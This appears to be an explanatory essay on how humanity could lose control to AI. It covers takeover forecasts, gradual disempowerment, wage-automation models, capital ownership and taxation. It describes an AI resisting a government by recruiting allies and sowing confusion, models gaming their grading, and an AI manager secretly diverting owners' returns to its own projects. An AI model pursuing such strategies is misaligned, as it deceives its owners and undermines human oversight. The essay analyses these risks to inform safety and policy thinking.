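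Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He put the chance over three years near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). If both figures assume the same inaction, they imply a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years, provided no takeover has happened by then.

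Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. The estimate for an actual takeover is lower, perhaps because AI with that ability might not use it.

The forecast is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, made an exception for very fast progress. In that case, Christiano expected something closer to the sudden takeover, perhaps inside a single AI laboratory. He now thinks people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. His reason for concern is also similar to the one he gave in 2019. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

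Even a fast AI takeover might be hard to recognize. Christiano said in a lecture that an AI system resisting a government could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements among its opponents (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A person on the street might not know whether AI was causing the trouble, or a government or technology company that was misusing it.

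These figures are one expert's judgement, and nobody can check them against a record of past takeovers, so they are less precise than percentages suggest. They still deserve attention because Christiano knows how AI companies train their models and had earlier argued against the more dramatic story.

### Automated firms and accumulating harms

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes a loss of control that could happen even if no machine wants power. In the version he wrote with Stuart Russell in 2023, which Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies automate their internal work to move faster, and then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are also faster. Eventually the companies form a closed loop, or "production web". An automated mine might supply a steelworks, which supplies a robot factory, which supplies the mine.

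These companies don't need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to keep the air breathable. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. He expected most of that risk to come between 2030 and 2040.

That number is very high for a process that requires machines to maintain and reproduce all of their own equipment, which no AI system is close to doing. But Critch's story doesn't need machines that scheme, so the objection that takeover stories depend on scheming doesn't apply to it.

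The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, which Kulveit and colleagues also quote, is that smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society until some event causes a collapse that it can't reverse. For instance, a country might have software that is easy to hack, courts that can't tell real evidence from fake, and a public that no longer believes official warnings. It could function with each of these problems for years, but a cyberattack on the electricity grid might then do damage that it can no longer repair.

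Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and observe that most of the literature on loss of control never defines the term. By their definition, AI far less capable than people can cause a loss of control just by disrupting things people rely on.

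Their point is correct, but the definition is broad enough to include a long power cut, and people have recovered from many of those. Kasirzadeh therefore has to show that the harms would add up faster than people repaired them. Her comparison of the danger to a frog in slowly heated water is inaccurate, because real frogs jump out.

### Five conditions for control

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI policy, starts from what control would require. Aguirre (2025), in *Control Inversion*, lists five properties of "meaningful human control". For the driverless delivery fleet, they would mean roughly this:

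| Property | In the delivery fleet |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | People can understand why the system closed a depot |
| Goal modification | They can make it put safety ahead of speed |
| Behavioural boundaries | They can forbid it to use a street, and it obeys |
| Decision override | They can reverse a particular decision |
| Emergency shutdown | They can stop every lorry at once |

Aguirre argues that people couldn't have this much control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One of his arguments is that people trying to control it would be competing against a faster and better strategist. Another is that companies and countries racing each other have reasons to weaken their own safeguards.

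Aguirre argues that people could lose control of even a perfectly loyal AI if it works much faster than they do. Aguirre imagines a company that runs 50 times faster than its human chief executive. The company does 50 hours of work during the chief executive's one-hour meeting and nearly two years of work during a two-week holiday. The staff could be devoted to their boss and still have to make almost every decision themselves, as Wiener's argument about fast machines implies.

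The five properties set a high standard for control. California did not understand Waymo's driving software when it stopped the company's cars from using freeways, and few shareholders could explain how their company sets its prices. A loyal company might also give its slow chief executive exactly what they wanted, even though they would have lost most of their cognitive control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that even an emergency shutdown may be unusable in practice if an organisation has no acceptable way to provide essential services afterwards. This is a more careful version of Butler's question about whether people could still stop.

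Aguirre doesn't think it matters much whether AI seizes power or receives it. The executive summary of his earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* says "we will grant power to it, or it will take it". The one alternative he allows is to build AI slowly from parts whose behaviour engineers can prove mathematically. He says this would require AI developers to reverse nearly all of their present priorities.

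### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest account of how people could lose control by granting power. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems, and mean by it how far something produces what people want. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments shape everybody's future. They currently give people a good deal of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
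2. Two things keep these systems aligned: deliberate human actions, and the systems' need for human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems depend on each other, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
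6. If the systems become misaligned enough, people will be disempowered, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Everything in the list could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum post about the paper, therefore calls this the baseline outcome even if researchers solve alignment for individual AI systems, and says people would probably not survive it for long.

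### Being needed

The deliberate actions in the second claim are *explicit* influence. People vote for a party, boycott a company or give money to a cause because they want to change something. *Implicit* influence comes from being needed. A delivery firm that needs drivers has to pay them enough to eat and live within reach of the depot, even if its owner never thinks about their welfare. Kulveit and colleagues say implicit influence is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

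Much explicit influence depends on people being needed. A strike is deliberate, but it works only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers. A boycott works only if the customers have money to withhold, and most people get their money by working. But a vote, at least formally, counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

The argument depends most on its third claim, which has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that institutions serve people partly because they need human participation, so they will probably serve people somewhat worse without that need. This is easy to believe, but it supports only a modest conclusion, since people could make up for the loss with better laws. The stronger version appears in the paper's summary, which describes alignment as stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". The conclusion that disempowerment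 would be permanent and worldwide requires something close to this stronger version.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. Most do no paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. So people can keep a good deal of influence after employers stop needing them. But retired people are a minority, and governments still need the workers around them, who love them and expect to retire one day themselves. We can't infer from their case what would happen if nobody were needed.

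There is no clean historical test of the stronger version, because every past society depended on human work. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as a reason for concern, but it is equally a reason to be unsure, since nobody has seen explicit influence succeed or fail in a society without that dependence. The best available evidence comes from places that need people less than usual, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

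### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture borrows from research that treats it as a kind of evolution, in which ideas, customs and beliefs compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and currencies, spread because they help people, while others spread like parasites, by exploiting people's weaknesses.

Until now, even harmful ideas have needed living people to carry them. This has limited the damage, because a belief that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, forbade their members to have children, so they depended on converts and orphans. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, but only a handful remain.

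AI could remove this limit if it created ideas, passed them on and acted on them. Acting on them matters most. A program that printed Shaker pamphlets forever would do little harm if nobody read them. But if AI agents ran companies or armies according to a harmful ideology, the ideology could go on hurting people after its human believers were gone.

Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became a moody and defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and companies trained later models on text that included these posts and articles. Models from other companies then behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

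Sydney shows that a pattern can pass from one AI to another through published text. But Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, so it doesn't show that culture can do without people. Companies have also learned to suppress it, and the paper describes the harm as small.

The authors expect people to welcome AI into culture for good reasons. AI can offer patience and affection that many people can't get from anyone else, and once friends and colleagues share a culture through AI, staying out becomes lonely. AI would also speed up the search for ideas that grip people, leaving people less time to develop what they call "cultural antibodies", such as the wariness of spam that people slowly learned.

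Human culture might flourish while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative* disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. In *absolute* disempowerment, people would also be worse off than before, for example because AI systems manipulated them so well that their own values no longer guided their actions.

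### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an aligned government might not correct a misaligned economy, or the reverse, because the misaligned system can influence the aligned one just as well. For example, companies can lobby the government that regulates them. Companies that invest heavily in AI also own most of the largest social media sites, so they can influence what people think about AI.

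A toy calculation, which is not from the paper, shows why the direction matters so much. Let *L* be the percentage of their influence that people have lost in each of three systems: the economy, culture and the state. Suppose that AI adoption within each system costs people one point a year, and that losses in the other two systems add or subtract a further *kL*. Then

*L*(next year) = *L* + 1 + *kL*.

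| What the links do | *k* | Loss after 10 years | Loss after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the loss | 0.1 | 16% | 98% |
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| Correct the loss | −0.1 | 7% | 9% |

The pressure from AI is the same in all three cases, but people lose nearly all their influence in one and less than a tenth of it in another. The cases look fairly similar for the first ten years, so people might not know which one they were in.

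The paper's example of the tobacco industry fits more than one row. For decades, cigarette companies used their money to influence both governments and public attitudes. Doctors, officials and voters were late to correct this, but many countries eventually restricted smoking, and attitudes to it changed a great deal. The authors worry that AI would take over much of the work that gave such people their influence.

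Attempts to restore human control over one system can also weaken it in another. If a government limits AI's influence on culture, it gains power over what people may say. If citizens get more direct power over the government, whoever shapes their opinions gains power too. Kulveit and colleagues add that the incentives to adopt AI are similar in every system, so people can't count on one system staying under human control while they fix the others.

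### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Who or what takes control | Must AI seek power? | Speed | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Machines that people depend on | No | Ages | Perhaps not even in 1863 |
| Bostrom and Carlsmith | AI systems with their own goals | Yes | Possibly sudden | No |
| *What failure looks like*, whimper | AI that pursues crude measures | No | Gradual | Less and less |
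| *What failure looks like*, bang | AI that seeks influence | Yes | Gradual, then sudden | No |
| Critch | Automated companies | No | Decades | Not after the loop closes |
| Kasirzadeh | Perhaps nobody | No | Gradual, then sudden | Only before the collapse |
| Aguirre | Superintelligent AI | No, but it may | Fast | No |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | No | Gradual | At first |

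The column on power-seeking matters most in practice. If researchers learned to build AI that never sought power, they would prevent the takeover that Bostrom and Carlsmith describe, but Critch's companies could still close their loop. Gradual disempowerment could also lead to a takeover, because a country that has already handed its banks and weapons to AI is easier for AI to seize.

### Three ways to be disempowered

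The accounts also describe different losses. Bales separates three:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses it for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, for example to get food and shelter or form friendships.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops.

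People could suffer one of these losses without the others. Bales imagines AI systems that settle the rest of the galaxy but leave humans in charge of most of the Earth's resources. People would live well and run their own affairs but have no say in nearly everything else civilisation did. The humans Butler describes would also be well fed, but they would have no say even in their own affairs.

Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI will acquire a lot of power, but argues that this alone wouldn't take power away from people. AI would clearly harm people if it used its power to control them. But that would require AI to be strong enough to overpower people yet weak enough to want their labour or fear their interference, and force would have to work better than trade. AI that could pay people or do without them would have less reason to control them.

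AI might also harm people without trying to control them, by taking the land and energy they need. This depends on the systems' goals. A trading system that has to advise on one purchase within the next minute has no reason to take a continent's land and energy, but one with the goal of always making more money, with no limit on time or method, might. Bales therefore concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and are most plausible if the AI also has unlimited goals. He considers the existing arguments for expecting such power and such goals speculative.

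The progress of 2026 has made very capable AI much more plausible. It is weaker evidence that AI will have unlimited goals, since an AI can solve a famous mathematics problem without having them. Bales's doubts about goals therefore still count against the takeover accounts.

These objections are weaker against gradual disempowerment, which Bales mostly leaves aside. He does mention that many systems with modest goals might together take what people need, just as locusts strip a field though each eats little. But the argument by Kulveit and colleagues still depends on AI being able to replace people in almost every role, including the physical work of keeping power stations running. It also assumes that institutions will stop serving people who are no longer useful, which is a claim about companies and governments more than about machines.

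## How could people lose control of the economy?

People influence what an economy produces by working, by buying, and by deciding what companies invest in, whom they hire and which suppliers they use.

Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that, on the measure they use, payments for labour have made up about 60% of it for over a century. Most people earn the money they spend, so those who lost paid work to AI would also lose much of their influence as buyers, unless they got money some other way.

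### Workers, buyers and decision-makers

Workers influence companies partly by choosing where to work. Suppose that a cigarette company has to pay its chemists 20% more than other employers do, because many chemists would rather work elsewhere. The extra pay works like a small tax on doing harm. If AI could do the chemistry, the company would no longer have to pay that extra 20%. Kulveit and colleagues expect harmful industries to find competent AI workers easily.

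Buyers can lose influence over companies while they still have money to spend. Someone who lets an AI assistant order their coffee no longer compares brands, so coffee companies have less reason to please the drinker and more reason to meet the assistant's criteria. The drinker may benefit, since an assistant could check every brand's pesticide tests, which few shoppers do. But the assistant might also favour whichever company pays its developer.

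Decision-makers can lose influence without losing their jobs or their money. A purchasing manager who approves every supplier that software recommends keeps a salary and a title but has little influence over the choice. Programs already make some choices in trading, logistics and product recommendation, though Kulveit and colleagues note that people still guide most economic activity. Influence over decisions could fade before the influence that comes from jobs and money, because a company can hand decisions to software long before it can replace everyone who works there.

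### Richer but less influential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's choices direct 90 of them. Decades later, it produces 1,000 units and people direct 200. They direct more than twice as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. The other 800 units might go to building computers for purposes that no person chose, and the usual economic statistics would still show a boom.

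In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. A household's income might double from $40,000 to $80,000 while the cost of its housing, food and heating rises from $25,000 to $90,000, because AI companies can outbid people for land and electricity. Businesses might also stop making things for people who have little to spend. Entertainment could stay cheap even if families couldn't pay their rent.

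Much less has to go wrong for people to suffer a relative loss than an absolute one. A fifth of a much larger economy would feed everyone easily unless the prices of land and energy rose far faster than people's incomes, and a government could prevent some of that by reserving farmland or electricity for people.

### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages would change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They treat work as a collection of very small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs for each. Walking on two legs over rough ground, for example, takes far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet. At any moment, machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and only people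 can do the rest. That threshold rises as computing improves.

The economy needs tasks of every kind, so planning more delivery routes is of little use if nobody can load the lorries. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that more of one task makes up only poorly for less of another, output is

*Y* = *A* / (Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²/*L*),

where Φ (phi) is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the amount of machinery, *L* is the amount of labour, and *A* is general productivity. The formula applies for as long as a worker is worth more than a machine. After that, output is just *A*(*K* + *L*).

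The following illustration uses invented numbers, with four units of machinery, one unit of labour, and *A* equal to 1.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because workers are scarce relative to machines. Each task that machines take over frees workers for the tasks only people can do, which limit total output. But workers also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. When machines can do 80% of tasks, all the workers share the remaining 20%. Each of those tasks then has as much labour as each automated task has machinery, so an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

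Wages therefore reach their lowest point while a fifth of the tasks still require people. If everyone stopped working at that point, output would fall to zero, so people as a group are still indispensable. They earn little because they compete with each other for the remaining work.

The table keeps the amount of machinery fixed, but companies would build more, which makes people scarce again. If machinery quadruples to 16 units when machines can do 80% of the tasks, the wage rises from 1 to 6.25. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do every task, adding machinery no longer raises the wage. It stays at 1, and with 16 units of machinery, workers get about 6% of output.

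They simulated four versions of the future:

| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by roughly 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always need people | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

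The five- and 20-year periods come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023, so the scenarios show what would follow from different speeds of progress and don't predict which will happen. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plainer overview of the same scenarios, adds that wages may fall even under business as usual if automation goes too fast.

### What the model assumes

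The result depends mainly on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. Korinek and Suh suggest that it may, because a brain can do only a limited amount of computing. If there is no maximum, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. AI progress in 2026 makes it easier to believe that a maximum exists and that machines could reach it, but most of that progress is in mathematics and software, and the model also has to cover other work, such as plumbing.

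The model contains no new kinds of task either. Korinek and Suh argue that the new jobs technology creates, which economists often cite in reply to fears about automation, recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for chatbots, for example, combines reading, judging and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do all the old tasks could then do any new job made from them.

They also assume that nobody minds whether a person or a machine does the work. But people may want human priests and judges even if machines could do the job as well, and Korinek and Suh show that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing. Governments could also slow automation to protect wages. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost all of its potential output.

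Two extensions of the model have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when some tasks always need people. In a business-as-usual simulation where that resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years. But if machines also do research, general productivity grows quickly, which raises the lowest level wages can reach. Workers could then receive a tiny share of output and still earn more than they do today.

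### Comparative advantage

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo described a case in which Portugal could make both wine and cloth with less labour than England, and both countries still gained from trade. Portugal did best to make wine, where its lead was larger, and buy its cloth from England. Some economists use this principle, called *comparative advantage*, to argue that people will always have work, even if AI is better at everything.

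Suppose an AI system can plan 100 delivery routes or handle 50 customer calls in an hour, while a person can plan one route or handle five calls. The AI is better at both, but every hour a person spends on calls saves the AI six minutes, in which it can plan ten more routes. A firm gains by hiring the person as long as an hour of human work costs less than six minutes of the AI's time.

The argument is correct, and it is consistent with Korinek and Suh's model, in which everyone still has work after full automation. But the work may not pay well. If an hour of the AI's time costs $100, the person's hour is worth at most $10. If companies build more chips and the price falls to $5, the person's hour is worth at most 50 cents. Cheap AI would make many goods cheaper too, so 50 cents might buy more than it does now, but it probably wouldn't buy more land.

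The gain also disappears if working with people takes too much effort. If the AI has to spend seven minutes explaining and checking each hour of human work, the firm does better without the person. The principle also assumes that both sides own what they bring and can refuse to trade. Horses and mules could do neither. American farms and cities once used more than 20 million of them, but by 1960 only about three million were left. Many could still have pulled loads, but their work was worth less than their feed. People are in a better position because they can own property and vote.

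### Living as owners

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse, this household gets richer because it collects the income from the machines. Many people respond to worries about lost jobs with a similar argument, that humanity could stop working and still run the economy as its owner.

Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* gives a reason to expect ownership to become more effective. Much of an economy's value today is in people's skills, and investors can't own workers, who may leave at any time. With human-level machines, most of the value would be in machines, land and ideas, which a person can own and control. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out an argument that goes further. If AI does all the work, including starting companies, and everyone has equally good AI investment advice,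 everyone would earn the same return. A person who owned a millionth of the world's wealth would keep a millionth of a much larger total.

This would protect people who already own a lot. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 10% of American households hold roughly 90% of household-owned shares, and most other people live on their wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* says that ordinary savers often can't invest directly in private AI companies, while very rich people can. It argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

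Generosity from the rich might still keep everyone comfortable. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. If it doubled every six months, that would take eight years. But people who live on gifts have little say over what the givers do with the other 99%, and powerful people might have less reason to care about everybody else, according to the essay.

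### What happened to the aristocrats

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that even the owners of capital would stay in charge. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landowning aristocrats who held most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but had at most a minor role within 100 to 200 years.

Aristocrats lost economic power partly because the best returns moved from land to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms they didn't own. In theory they could have bought a share of every firm, but even today nobody can buy into every start-up. Aristocrats also knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus as rent. They didn't know what a factory would earn, so the industrialists kept much of the gain. Millidge expects AI systems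 to keep some of the gains from their work in the same way, and then to invest those gains.

Even small losses to newcomers add up. If newcomers get 1% of new value in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls by half in 69 rounds. If they get 10%, it takes seven rounds. Millidge thinks the real figure was above 50% in the Industrial Revolution and still is today.

The comparison has an important gap. The industrialists were people, so wealth passed from one group of humans to another and humanity as a whole lost none of it. For humanity's share to shrink, AI systems would have to keep what they earn, and the law currently doesn't let them own anything. Millidge recommends preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves, which amounts to making sure AI systems still can't keep what they earn.

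The Grosvenors, an aristocratic family whose fields became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest families in Britain, though they don't govern the country. Millidge grants that nearly everyone might live better than people do now even as humanity's share of wealth approached zero. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, found that prospect much less troubling if AI systems deserve to inherit the future as human children do. This is an argument for accepting the loss of control, and it doesn't settle whether people would lose it.

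### Owners who can't judge their managers

Millidge also argues that owners have little control over their companies, which would be a problem even if no AI ever owned anything. Managers know how a company works and think about it all day. An investor with $10,000 spread evenly over 500 companies has only $20 in each, so they have no reason to spend an evening on any one company's accounts. In practice, such investors can prevent the worst abuses and do little else. They would have even less control if the managers were AI systems that worked faster than the investors did, in industries the investors didn't understand.

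People could lose control of the economy without noticing. Suppose an AI manager could earn its owners 9% a year but pays them 6% and spends the difference on its own projects. After 30 years, $10,000 would have grown to about $57,000 instead of about $133,000. The owners would have done well by any standard they know, and nothing in the accounts would look like theft.

Competition can expose this kind of waste, because a rival that pays 9% will attract investors. But if a few similar models ran most large companies, those companies might all pay 6%, and no one would know that 9% was possible.

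Ownership therefore seems to preserve people's influence as buyers much better than their influence as decision-makers. Dividends can replace wages as spending money, and companies would still want that money. But managers would decide what to build, whom to buy from and where to invest, leaving the owners to choose among products.

### Companies run by AI

American law still puts people at the top of companies. Delaware, where many large ones are registered, requires every director to be human. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name.

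The proposal is meant to make it possible to identify which AI system made a decision. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

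If A-corps existed, each of their actions would need a secure digital certificate linking it to a human owner. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AI systems. A court could fine an A-corp that broke the law, which would give its AI manager a reason to avoid harm.

The A-corp plan would also give AI managers control of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving those that are good at keeping their resources and pursuing consistent goals. That process doesn't favour goals that the owners share. The rule that owners must be identifiable people would help to close Millidge's leak, since on paper all the wealth would belong to humans, but it wouldn't help an owner who can't tell what the manager is doing. Arbel and colleagues list "AI Oligarchy and Gradual Disempowerment" among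 the objections to their plan.

### Taxing AI use

If wages shrink, governments could tax AI and give people the money. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces. AI companies usually charge by the token, so with a 10% token tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed.

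Their case begins with how much governments rely on taxing work. In a formula that they take from Korinek and Lockwood, the most that a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* (epsilon) measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, and under 10% when capital gets 90%.

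Governments would collect the token tax where people use the AI, so countries without data centres would get some of the money. Because AI companies could under-report their tokens, the cloud companies that run the models would check the count. If that failed, governments would apply a standard rate based on average use or inspect the model directly. Companies that run models on their own computers are harder to check, and Irwin and colleagues list this as a problem researchers still have to solve. They also discuss objections that the tax could discourage innovation and that the countries leading in AI could block it.

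The token tax is also proposed as a kind of robot tax, meant to remove an employer's incentive to choose AI over workers. But it would apply only to final consumption and exempt AI that one business sells to another. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would be using the AI to produce insurance, so it would apparently owe nothing. The tax could pay for people to keep buying things, but it would do little to keep them in work. A government that no longer depended on taxing wages would also have to choose to spend the money on them.

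### Pay and jobs in 2026

American employees' wages and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that workers, companies and others earn from production. Employees are on course to get less than half of it over the full year, for the first time since records began in 1929.

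Employees' pay can rise even as their share of total income falls. If their pay grows by 4% and all other income by 10%, a share of 50% falls to 48.6%. Corporate profits have in fact grown considerably faster than pay.

AI can't have started the decline. In a November speech, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, used a different measure, workers' share of national income. That share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War, began to fall in 2001 and reached a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The two measures, and the one Kulveit and colleagues use, count different things, so the gaps between them aren't evidence of a trend. AI may be adding to the fall now, but the totals don't show how much of the fall it caused. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise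 Living Standards* (2026), Barr also considers the opposite possibility, that AI will help lower- and middle-income workers the most.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for AI's effects on employment in the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million Americans a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate human tasks.

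Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses, and they don't claim that AI caused the gap. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Irwin and colleagues cite a 16% rise in unemployment from an earlier version of the study, but that version reported a 16% relative fall in employment.

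Some of the evidence points towards AI. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so expensive borrowing probably isn't the whole explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that results vary across studies, and their own figures for workers of all ages are much less dramatic. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with about 6% in the whole sample.

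Even perfect data on pay and jobs wouldn't show who makes the decisions. Suppose one delivery firm employs 100 drivers, but AI chooses their routes, the firm's suppliers and whom it hires. Another firm has driverless lorries and five employees, who make all of those choices. The first firm pays out far more of its income in wages, but people have more control of the second. To detect a shift in who decides, statisticians would have to ask companies how many of their investments, hires and contracts a person had chosen, and how often anyone had rejected the software's proposals.

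## How could people lose control of government?

Voters who lost influence over companies could still use the government to get some of it back, for example by taxing AI companies or breaking them up. This works only if people keep control of the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will. They think governments answer to citizens partly because they need what citizens provide, and AI could provide much of it instead.

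### Kings who needed money

The history behind this argument comes mainly from the sociologist Charles Tilly. His *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) compares European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. Kings needed soldiers to defeat their rivals, and they needed loans and taxes to pay those soldiers. They didn't set out to build parliaments. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their king to live on the income from his own property and to levy taxes only for war. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income.

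When people vigorously resisted paying taxes, rulers won their cooperation by guaranteeing rights and granting representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which then limited later rulers. Rulers also needed help governing, because no king could control anything much larger than a city-state by force alone, or afford enough officials to reach every village. Before the French Revolution, European governments therefore relied on local landowners and magistrates, who used their own discretion and might side with rebels.

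Tilly contrasts these states with newer ones that got their weapons and training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union. Rulers of the newer states did not need to bargain with the population to build an army, and the army could then overshadow every other institution.

The theory is less certain than its fame suggests. Tilly admitted that the essay came with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". States that needed their people also didn't always give them rights. Prussia, for example, had a small population and wanted an army to match its larger neighbours', and it built an immense military bureaucracy. According to a post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva, other writers damaged the theory by turning an account of one region and period into a law for all times and places.

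Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to modern states. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later.

### Half the workers stop paying

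Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 60 of them from workers. If half the workers withhold payment, the state loses 30 units and probably can't pay its army or its pensioners. If AI did most of the work and workers supplied only 6 of the 100 units, the state would lose just 3 units in the same protest, which it could cover by delaying a few road repairs.

Tax strikes are rare, partly because employers usually deduct the tax before workers see it. Day to day, the source of a government's revenue affects what it has reason to care about. If wages rise by 10% and tax rates stay the same, the first state gains 6 units and the second gains 0.6. The first therefore has a strong financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work, while the second has to do so out of principle or because voters insist.

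Both states have the same number of votes, but ignoring them is riskier for the government of the first. If a president cancelled an election there, and half the workers and some companies stopped paying taxes in response, the government could lose up to half its budget. Workers alone could do little to the second state's budget.

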